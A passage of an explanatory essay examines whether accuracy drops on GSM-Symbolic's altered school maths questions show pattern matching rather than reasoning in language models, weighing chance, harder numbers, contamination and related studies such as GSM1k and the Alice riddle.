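# Does a One-Standard-Deviation Drop in Accuracy on Altered Questions Show That Language Models Match Patterns Instead of Reasoning?

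## The GSM-Symbolic experiment and the one-standard-deviation remark

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. They can solve many school mathematics problems, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might work out what the problem requires, or it might match patterns, producing an answer that resembles solutions in its training data. One way to investigate is to change a test question in a way that shouldn't affect the method of solution, such as replacing the names or numbers, and see whether the model still gets the answer right. Researchers call such a change a perturbation.

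In October 2024, a team at Apple took 100 questions from a popular school maths test, generated 50 altered versions of each, and compared 25 models' scores on the old and new questions (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, *GSM-Symbolic*, 2025). Most models did somewhat worse on the new ones.

GSM-Symbolic reports in Section 4.1 that a model's score on the 100 original questions is "often more than one standard deviation away from the center" of its scores on the altered versions, frequently on the high side, and gives the count as 21 of 25 models. It offers leaked test questions as one possible explanation. The paper later goes further, concluding that the models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to true logical reasoning. Whether a drop of about that size can support this conclusion depends a good deal on how the new questions were made and what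 the standard deviation measures.

### The original questions and the templates

The popular test is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers compose the problems. Each takes two to eight steps and needs little more than basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. After quality checks, the team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain an error that makes them unusable. They also avoided problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details, so that a good score on the test portion would reflect more than familiarity with the training portion. Even the largest models of 2021 did poorly on the test. By 2024, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, answered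 95 percent of it correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately reversed the rule about templates. They picked 100 of the 1,319 test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with blanks and writing rules for filling them.

In their example, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A recently bought tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the solver must find how many balls came in the tube. The solver adds the three known numbers (31 + 8 + 9 = 48) and subtracts the sum from the total (62 − 48 = 14).

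The template replaces Sophie with a name from a list, and the nephew may become a cousin or a brother. The numbers of blocks, animals and rings each range from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500, and the answer, which is the number of balls, from 85 to 200. The blocks, animals, rings and balls must add up to the total. For example, with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and a total of 225, the answer is 100. The steps are the same as in the original question, but the numbers are larger.

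The team ran several checks on the templates. In problems that involve division, a condition ensures that the answer is a whole number. Software confirmed that no number from the original question remained in the template by accident. People read ten random examples from every template, and after the models were tested, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks guard against broken questions, but they do less to ensure that the new questions are as easy as the old ones.

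### The design of the test

The team had 50 variants of each of 100 questions and arranged these 5,000 variants in 50 sets. Each set contains one variant of every original question, making it a new version of the same 100-question test. A model therefore gets one score on the original questions and 50 scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of their method, since most benchmarks give one score on a fixed list of questions and do not show how much that score would change if the list were different.

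The prompt puts the same eight worked examples before each question. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), which repeats the experiment with 20 of the models, prints them in full. The examples are easy, with no more than two steps each and no number larger than 74. In one, 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive; in another, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 and then 2. Each solution sets out its reasoning in a few short sentences before stating the final answer, which encourages the model to do the same. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting.

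The model then answers each question once. At each step it picks the most probable continuation (greedy decoding), so the same question should always produce the same answer. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview are exceptions, because OpenAI did not let outside users control this setting and the models' answers changed between attempts. For the other 23 models, differences in accuracy between sets of variants come from the new names and numbers, not from randomness in the output.

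Of the 25 models, 21 are open models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. They are small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other four are OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. All 25 date from 2024 or slightly earlier, so *GSM-Symbolic* is evidence about that generation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a re-run that included two newer models from Anthropic, concluded that the original paper's observations no longer describe the leading systems.

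Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions with more steps and questions with an added irrelevant clause. The remark about one standard deviation applies only to the variants without these additions.

### The scores

The table lists five of the 25 models to show the range of results. The accuracy drop is the score on the original questions minus the average score on the variants, in percentage points. The last column is that drop divided by the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

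| Model | Original questions (%) | Variants, average (%) | Standard deviation across sets | Accuracy drop | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

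Gemma2-9b loses almost 8 points, while GPT-4o loses practically none. The last column, which gives the drop in standard deviations, can mislead. o1-preview loses little more than half as many points as Phi-3.5-mini, but its figure in that column is slightly larger because its scores hardly vary from set to set. A model close to 100 percent has little room to vary, so losing a few questions looks like a large drop by this measure.

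Accuracy also varies widely between sets compared with the size of the drops. Gemma2-9b's best and worst results on the 50 sets differ by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. A single new version of the test could therefore have shown a much bigger drop than the average, or none at all.

In the full table, 20 models score more than one standard deviation higher on the original questions than on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, scores more than one standard deviation lower. The count of 21 is therefore correct if it includes differences in both directions, but it should be 20 if it includes only models that score higher on the original questions by that margin.

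The table also gives Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct the same variant average, 74.6, and the same standard deviation to two decimal places, although they are different models (the second was trained further to follow instructions). Four pairs of Gemma models match in the same way. Two different models are very unlikely to agree so closely over 5,000 questions, and the most likely explanation is that someone entered one model's results in both rows. When Długosz and colleagues ran these ten models again, the models in each pair had clearly different scores.

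The largest drop in the table (Gemma-7b, 24.4 points) and the largest rise (Llama3-8b, 13.6 points) both belong to models in the suspect pairs. In the re-run, Gemma-7b dropped by only 0.3 points and Llama3-8b dropped by 7.6. Less suspect results changed too. Llama3-8b-instruct, which showed no drop in the original experiment, lost 7.1 points in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues think that the downloadable model files may have changed in the meantime, or that small details of the prompt differed. Whatever the reason, the figure for any single model deserves some caution.

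The paper also uses two different baselines. Its bar chart measures each model's drop from its score on all 1,319 test questions, while the remark about one standard deviation uses the score on the 100 questions from which the templates were made. Phi-3.5-mini scores 84.9 percent on the full test and 88 percent on the 100 questions, so its drop is 2.8 points from the first baseline and 5.9 from the second. The 100 questions are the closer comparison because the variants were all made from them. But with that baseline, the statement that every model drops is no longer true, because Llama3-8b-instruct and o1-mini both do slightly better on the variants.

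### The statistical terms

The argument over these numbers depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse. Phi-3.5-mini, which answered 88 of 100 questions correctly, can serve as an example for most of them.

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. The remark refers to the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 50 sets of variants, which is 3.4 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

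A standard error is the expected size of the chance error in an estimate. If the 100 original questions count as a random sample from a much larger stock of similar questions, the usual formula for the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.88 and n = 100, the standard error is about 3.2 points. This is close to the standard deviation across sets, which is not very surprising because both concern scores on 100 questions, but they measure different things. The standard deviation across sets measures how much the score varied when the names and numbers changed but the 100 underlying problems stayed the same, while the standard error estimates how much it would vary across different samples of 100 problems.

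A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova and colleagues' ICLR Blogposts critique of the Apple paper, uses a standard procedure called the Wilson score interval. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from roughly 80 to 93 percent.

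The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By the common convention, which is used here, a difference is significant at the 95 percent level if its p-value is below 0.05. In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, the accuracy of one Gemma2-9b model dropped by 3.4 points with a p-value of 0.23, so the drop was not significant, though this does not prove that the true drop is zero.

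Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is a separate issue from sampling. All 1,319 GSM8K test questions have been public since 2021, so they could easily have ended up in the web text on which developers train their models.

### Four readings of the drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues came to favour the view that the drop reveals pattern matching, in which the models imitate solution steps from their training data and this imitation breaks down when the details change. If contamination is the cause, the models had already seen some of the original questions, which inflated their score on that set. Chance could also produce a gap, since a score on only 100 questions can easily land several points above or below a model's real level. The variants may also be harder, because they tend to contain larger numbers (a number shift), and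 a model that chooses the right steps can still get the arithmetic wrong.

These explanations can all be true together. The critique from ICLR Blogposts makes this point about contamination and harder numbers, and it applies to the others too. Suppose that Phi-3.5-mini had memorised two of the 100 original questions, that larger numbers cost it another two points on the variants, and that bad luck cost it two more. The table would show a drop of about 6 points, the same as if the model had merely imitated familiar solutions and failed whenever a variant differed too much from them.

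## The view that the drop reveals pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as the process by which a human or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. Because the goal must be novel, a student who remembers that the answer to the toy problem is 14 hasn't reasoned by this definition, and neither has one who copies the steps of a worked solution from memory.

Mirzadeh and colleagues think language models do something between remembering and reasoning. In their view, a model answers a question by finding the closest material it saw in training and following the solution there. This goes beyond rote memory, because the model can match abstract steps as well as words. For example, a model that has seen many problems in which several parts make up a total might learn to add the known parts and subtract them from the total, whether the parts are toys or apples.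 Mirzadeh and colleagues don't count this as formal reasoning, and they expect it to become unreliable as questions move away from the training data. They cite earlier work in support, among them a 2022 paper by Razeghi and colleagues. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* found that models do better on material that is more frequent in their training data.

### The argument in steps

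The argument from the accuracy drop to this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The drop is real. The models are less accurate on altered questions in general, and the gap is not an accident of the 100 questions in the sample.
2. The variants are no harder than the original questions.
3. A solver that reasoned would not lose accuracy when only the names and numbers change.
4. So the models do not reason, and match patterns instead.

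"The view that most of the drops could be chance" and "What the one, two and 95 percent levels test" cover premise 1. "The view that the altered questions are harder" covers premise 2, and "How steady a reasoner's answers should be" covers premise 3. Premise 3 also assumes that the solver had never seen the original questions, since even a good reasoner would score higher on questions whose answers it already knew. "The view that models had seen the original questions" covers that assumption.

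Even if all three premises hold, they don't justify so strong a conclusion. Phi-3.5-mini lost 5.9 points but still answered 82 percent of the variants correctly. A drop of this size could show that the model sometimes relies on resemblance, but not that it always does. For GPT-4o, which lost only 0.1 points, the argument fails at its first premise. Mirzadeh and colleagues make a more careful argument, presenting the absence of genuine reasoning as a hypothesis. They also rely on more than the one drop, arguing that accuracy falls further the more a question changes.

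### Names, numbers and clauses

To separate the effects of names and numbers, the team changed only the names (of people, places, foods or currencies) in some variants and only the numbers in others. They report the results in charts, without exact averages. When only the names changed, the models' scores on the original questions were much closer to the centre of their scores on the variants. Changing only the numbers lowered accuracy more and made it vary more from set to set, and changing names and numbers together strengthened both effects.

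This is roughly what the pattern-matching view predicts, if a new name leaves a question close to familiar examples and new numbers take it further away. But accuracy would also fall this way if the new numbers simply made the arithmetic harder. The names-only variants avoid this problem because their arithmetic stays the same, but average accuracy on them hardly moved. Scores still varied between sets, which struck Mirzadeh and colleagues because they would not expect that from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

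For most models, accuracy fell much further when the team added clauses that the solver has to use. In one question, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. Removing the second price leaves a single multiplication, 60 × $0.60 = $36. Adding a third price of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes gives $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, and also adding a 25 percent discount on bills above $10 lowers the total to $18.

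The table gives the average accuracy of three models at each level, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets. Phi-3-mini is another of Microsoft's Phi models.

| Model | One clause fewer (%) | Variants (%) | One clause more (%) | Two clauses more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.9 (2.4) | 80.7 (2.9) | 63.4 (5.6) | 37.5 (5.8) |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 (1.6) | 94.9 (1.9) | 93.9 (2.6) | 88.0 (3.4) |
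| o1-preview | 93.6 (1.7) | 92.7 (1.8) | 95.4 (1.7) | 94.0 (2.4) |

Phi-3-mini loses 5 points at the first step, 17 at the second and 26 at the third. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the number of reasoning steps grows linearly while accuracy falls at an increasing rate, and take this as a sign that the models aren't reasoning formally. The Phi-3-mini figures rule out the simple alternative that every clause adds the same small risk of a slip. If that were so, the model would keep the same share of its correct answers each time, but it keeps 94 percent of them at the first step, 79 percent at the second and 59 percent at the third.

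However, the clauses may not be equally difficult. A discount that applies only above a certain price may be harder to handle than another price per minute, and the team notes that a clause doesn't always add exactly one reasoning step. More importantly, the extra clause changes how the question is solved, so these questions are not perturbations in the sense used so far. People would presumably also make more mistakes on the longer phone bill. The team didn't give the questions to people, so they can't show that the models' accuracy declines faster than a reasoner's would.

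The other two rows of the table are less favourable to the pattern-matching view. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changes until the second clause is added, when it falls by about 6 points. o1-preview's accuracy barely changes, and is slightly higher with two extra clauses than with none. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview is robust at every level of difficulty, but they group it with the other models because it did much worse when a clause was irrelevant.

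The researchers also trained a Phi-3.5 model further on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, made from 50 templates not used in the test. The model got slightly better at questions with one extra clause and worse at questions with two. This is better evidence for their view than the falling scores alone, since a solver that had learned to handle one added clause should also be able to handle two. But it is one training run on one small model, and further training can damage a model's other abilities.

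### Does rising variance mean that matching gets harder?

In the table, the standard deviations tend to rise as accuracy falls. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as further support. They argue that if models search for similar examples, harder questions make the search more difficult and the results more erratic.

The critique from ICLR Blogposts offers a simpler explanation for the increase in variation. Suppose that a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct answers then has a variance of N × p × (1 − p), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. Both are largest when p is one half and shrink towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that starts near 90 percent and falls towards 50 will therefore show more variation, regardless of how it solves the problems.

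For example, GPT-4o's p on the ordinary variants is 0.949, so the variance over 100 questions is 100 × 0.949 × 0.051 = 4.8, and the standard deviation is 2.2 points. With two extra clauses, p is 0.88, the variance is 100 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 10.6, and the standard deviation is 3.2 points. The measured standard deviations are 1.9 and 3.4 points, so the formula accounts for most of the rise.

The formula is less accurate for Phi-3-mini. With one added clause, it predicts a rise in the standard deviation from 3.9 to 4.8 points, but the measured value almost doubles, from 2.9 to 5.6. Mistral-7b-v0.1 is a sharper test because its accuracy starts below one half, so its variance should shrink as the questions get harder. One extra clause lowers its accuracy from 41.1 to 17.4 percent. The formula predicts that the standard deviation will fall from 4.9 to 3.8 points, but it rises from 3.4 to 4.8. A second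 clause lowers accuracy to 5.5 percent and the standard deviation to 2.6, close to the predicted 2.3.

So the reply explains why variance should usually rise, but not all of the rise in these smaller models. Part of the reason may be that the formula treats all questions as equally difficult. If a model always solved some questions and always failed others, whatever the names and numbers, its score would be the same on every set. This seems partly true of the ordinary variants, since both models' scores vary less on them than the formula predicts. Adding a clause may reduce the number of questions that a model reliably gets right or wrong. That would fit pattern matching, but also a model that has learned the method and makes more mistakes in longer calculations.

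### Token bias

Mirzadeh and colleagues also rely on two studies by other teams from a few months earlier. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where a superficial change in wording shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction. They call this token bias, after the tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models process.

The best-known example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. People are told that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

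Jiang and colleagues generated 500 new problems of this kind and gave each one to the models twice, with a different solved example in the prompt each time. One example was the classic Linda problem, and the other was the same problem rewritten around someone called Bob.

Because each problem appears in both conditions, the team could use McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where the two results differ. If the name makes no difference, the model should succeed only with Linda on about half of these problems and only with Bob on the rest. GPT-4-turbo, a leading OpenAI model of the time, succeeded only with Linda on 110 problems and only with Bob on 13. That split is nearly nine standard deviations from an even one, and the change to the example lowered the model's accuracy by about 19 points.

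The team tested nine models, each with and without an instruction to think step by step. The Bob example made results significantly worse in 16 of the 18 cases, after a correction for multiple tests. Mistral Large lost more than 50 points. GPT-4o lost about 8 points with the instruction and none without it.

This is stronger statistical evidence than a drop of one standard deviation, and harder arithmetic can't explain it. The most natural reading is that the Linda problem appeared many times in the models' training data, and that seeing it again helped them recognise the trick.

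The results of the other tests are weaker than the paper's text suggests. When the team replaced celebrities' names in the problems with ordinary ones, they wrote that they could reject the hypothesis of no effect in every case, but their table shows a significant result in only 19 of 54. That test had just 100 problems, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. In another test, they substituted other words for "all" and "some" in faulty arguments of the form "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly". They reported an effect in most cases, but the table shows one in 23 out of 54.

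The title of the paper calls language models "not yet genuine reasoners", which is again a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. GPT-4-turbo's result was the same on 377 of the 500 problems whether the example was about Linda or Bob. People get the Linda problem wrong too, and few would conclude that people can't reason. The test does establish that familiar wording helped most of these models, all of which were available by mid-2024.

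### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built their test around one short riddle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The team calls this the Alice in Wonderland problem and first described it in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024).

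They used four versions with small numbers. In the third, Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother, so the answer is 5. In the fourth, she has 4 brothers and 1 sister, so the answer is 2. They gave each version to GPT-4 (the June 2023 release) 60 times with each of several prompts. It was right almost every time on the fourth version and almost never on the third. With 60 attempts, chance would typically move a score by 6 or 7 points at most, so it can't explain a difference of nearly 100 points.

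GPT-4 averaged about 48 percent over the four versions, and that average alone would not have shown the swing. GPT-4o averaged 59 percent, and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, averaged 51 percent. Both also did far better on some versions than on others. Most of the other models scored below 40 percent, and many scored close to zero.

The team then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the opening sentence and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last of these has the same answer as the riddle, M + 1. Models that had failed the riddle did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could evidently add one to a small number and keep track of a family. They had trouble counting Alice among her brother's sisters, and whether they succeeded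 depended on details that shouldn't matter. This is a clear case of fragility, in which a solver handles one version of a question but fails another that the same method would solve.

A further experiment comes close to showing pattern matching directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the riddle became public, and solved all four versions almost perfectly. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on a similar riddle, not yet public, that involved both Alice and Bob. The team suspected that the original riddle was in the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a result, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had scored near zero on the riddle, on examples made from the same template. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent on most versions of the original but remained poor on the riddle with both children. Llama could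 also solve the version with Bob in Alice's place, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers, but it had not learned the idea behind the riddle.

Even so, Nezhurina and colleagues describe larger models' ability to reason as real but fragile. They found fully correct explanations among the answers of these models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also don't regard the Apple results as good evidence of a breakdown in strong models, because they think those results show that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B handle altered school maths problems well. Their own evidence is more dramatic, but it comes from one family of riddles, and they name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

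The 2026 paper adds tests of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The team used a variation about male and female friends because the original riddle was widely known. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model from January 2025, averaged 59 percent, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20 percent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the riddle. A smaller reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 94 percent on a well-known test of competition mathematics and 0.3 percent on the riddle about friends.

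OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did better, averaging above 70 percent with only small differences between versions, although the team couldn't rule out that the models had seen similar riddles in training. On a longer puzzle about circles of colleagues, in which only one number changed, o1-preview fell below 60 percent on one version and stayed above 80 percent on another. The newest OpenAI model in the study, o3-mini, was released in January 2025, so these swings come from models that are now almost two years old.

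## The view that models had seen the original questions

Leaked questions may explain the models' higher scores on the original questions, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on the Alice riddle. Right after the remark about one standard deviation, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the models' training data and gave their scores an "optimistic bias".

On this view, seeing the original questions in training raises a model's score on them but not on the variants, which didn't exist yet. The variant score is then the more accurate measure of what the model can do, and the drop shows how much the original score was inflated.

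The share of questions a model has memorised may have to be larger than its drop in accuracy. Suppose that a model solves a share *a* of new questions and has memorised a random share *f* of the original ones. It gets all the memorised questions right and a share *a* of the rest, so its original score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*. Subtracting *a* gives a drop of *f*(1 − *a*). For Phi-3.5-mini, *a* is 0.821 and the drop is 0.059, so *f* is about 0.33. The model would need to have memorised about 33 of the 100 questions, because it would have solved most of those 33 anyway. Six would be enough only if it would otherwise have got all six wrong.

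By the same formula, memorisation adds little to a strong model's score. If GPT-4o had memorised half of the original questions, its score would have risen by only about 2.5 points. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't show that a strong model's training data excluded the original questions.

### What the model remembers

A model can remember an answer, a solution or a type of question, and each affects its score on the variants differently. If it has memorised only that the answer to the toy problem is 14, that won't help once the numbers change. But a model that has memorised the steps of the solution may be able to apply them to the new numbers. In that case the leak raises its score on the variants too, so the drop in accuracy understates the leak's effect.

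Familiarity with a type of question is harder to classify. OpenAI published 7,473 GSM8K practice questions with solutions for training, so using them is hardly cheating. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) still treats this familiarity as a milder form of contamination. A model that has seen three questions of one type may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only something like "muscle memory" for the next. Changing the numbers does little to remove this advantage. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to altered questions in general, because they still depend on the same patterns of reasoning as the originals.

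In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Ten copies made little difference to the models' scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell back to practically zero.

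So memory alone can produce a high score, which can disappear when the questions change slightly. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't otherwise solve competition problems, so they had no other way to answer when memory failed. Other models' memory may also depend less on exact wording. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier evidence that paraphrased test questions in the training data also inflate scores.

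### GSM1k, a new test matched to the old one

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used a new test, GSM1k, to check whether models had already seen questions from GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write questions in the style of GSM8K without help from language models, and kept the new test private. A model that had learned grade school maths should do about equally well on both tests, so a lower score on GSM1k would suggest that a model had memorised parts of GSM8K.

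The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions and wrote a new one with a given number of steps, so that GSM1k would have the same mix of short and long problems. Someone else then solved the question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 questions remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team removed questions until the sizes matched as closely as possible, leaving 1,205. This guards against the difference in number size that complicates GSM-Symbolic.

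The team also had people who hadn't written any of the questions check how well the two tests matched. Shown four GSM8K questions and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Another group solved an average of 4.1 questions from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k in 15 minutes, so the new test may be slightly easier. In a third check, the team found little difference between the two tests for models whose training data were older than GSM8K, but this evidence was weaker because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1 percent of the questions on either.

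The largest gap among the 63 models was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new questions in almost every version and size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 6.2 points. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing or gained. GPT-4o scored 0.2 points lower on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher. Each test had over 1,200 questions, so chance affects these results less than it would with 100 questions, and 17 of the models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the 95 percent level.

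Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' results. Their developers may have removed test questions more carefully, or the models may be so good at maths that a leak would barely raise their scores. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was, in their reading, the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. This argument is a little weak, since Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a gap of just 0.9 points. But the formula for the drop also supports the second explanation, because a model that solves 93 percent of new questions and has memorised a quarter of GSM8K would gain less than 2 points from memorisation.

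The gaps also depend on the prompt. The main results come from prompts with five worked examples from GSM8K's practice questions. When the team instead used the eight easy examples that also appear in the GSM-Symbolic experiment, the number of significant gaps fell from 17 to 12. The table compares the two experiments for the six models that appear in both, leaving out those whose GSM-Symbolic results look like copying errors. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model did better on the new questions.

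| Model | Drop on GSM-Symbolic | Drop on GSM1k, GSM8K examples | Drop on GSM1k, easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 6.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 11.5 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

All five of the smaller models lost more accuracy on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM1k, with either prompt. Leaks alone would more likely produce the opposite result, because the GSM1k questions are entirely new, whereas a GSM-Symbolic variant keeps the underlying problem, so a memorised solution could still help. Something else probably contributed to the drop on GSM-Symbolic. The comparison is rough, though, because the GSM-Symbolic figures are based on the same 100 original questions for every model, and a slightly easier GSM1k would hide part of the effect of a leak.

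### Do the models with larger gaps know the text?

A gap between two tests is indirect evidence of a leak. Zhang and colleagues checked more directly by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probabilities tend to be higher for text it saw in training. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the number of characters to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

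Models that were more likely to generate text from GSM8K tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This supports the idea that some models had memorised part of the test, but it leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further training in maths, had a gap of 7.2 points but was relatively unlikely to generate the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training process passed on correct chains of reasoning for GSM8K even if the questions themselves never appeared. The Llemma models were likely to generate the text but had hardly any gap. Their developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8K questions in it, so a small leak evidently doesn't have to raise the score.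 Developers can also favour a benchmark without leaking it, for instance by collecting similar questions for training or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

### Completing half a question

Another test gives the model only the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8 percent. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, both models scored zero.

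In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which is too little to deduce the rest of the question. The related model Qwen2.5-7B still completed the question correctly (whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and worked out the correct answer, 7.

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026), an audit of seven open models, found that the method can err in both directions. It can raise false alarms when little text is missing, because many problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition, end in a short request that a model can guess, such as "Find m+n". Given the first 80 percent of each problem from the 2026 contest, the models completed 6.2 percent of the problems exactly, although all seven were older than the contest. Given 60 percent or less, they completed none, so the main result of Wu and colleagues stands.

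To distinguish memory from guessing on MATH-500, Anand counted a close match only if models from other families had failed to produce one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had matches that counted on about 11 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for every model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

The test can also miss a leak, so passing it is weak evidence that a model's training data were clean. DeepSeek made one of the audited models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and that model completed only 2.6 percent of the problems exactly. It may have kept the benefit of the leaked questions and lost the ability to reproduce them, though Anand doesn't regard this as proven.

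Leaks remain a concern with newer models. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess a hidden answer option. They succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated questions.

### What contamination predicts

If contamination causes a drop, the drop should be larger on tests that people have copied widely online and should disappear on tests that nobody has published. Harder arithmetic would lower scores on the variants whether or not the original questions were public, and so would a habit of matching patterns that fails when details change. Chance would not make the drop consistently larger on either kind of test.

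School competitions allow a rough check because they produce new problems every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on the same two years of HMMT, a less prominent university-run tournament. They used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. On the AIME, many models did better on the older problems than expected from the human results, often by 10 to 20 percent and in one case by about 40 percent. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. The exact figures are uncertain because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, but a larger gap on the better-known contest is what we would expect if models had seen the older problems in training.

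If models had seen the original questions and remembered only their exact text, accuracy should drop even when only the wording changes, which harder arithmetic would not explain. But in the GSM-Symbolic variants that changed only names, average accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the most brittle kind of memory, which Schaeffer and colleagues produced in their small models.

Changing only the names in a question doesn't rule out contamination altogether. In the question about Sophie's toys, for example, replacing her name leaves the 31 blocks, the 62 toys and nearly every other word in place, and a model could easily recognise the question from those. A better test would reword the GSM8K questions completely and keep their numbers. The larger drop on variants with new numbers could come from either contamination or harder arithmetic.

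### From a leak to the absence of reasoning

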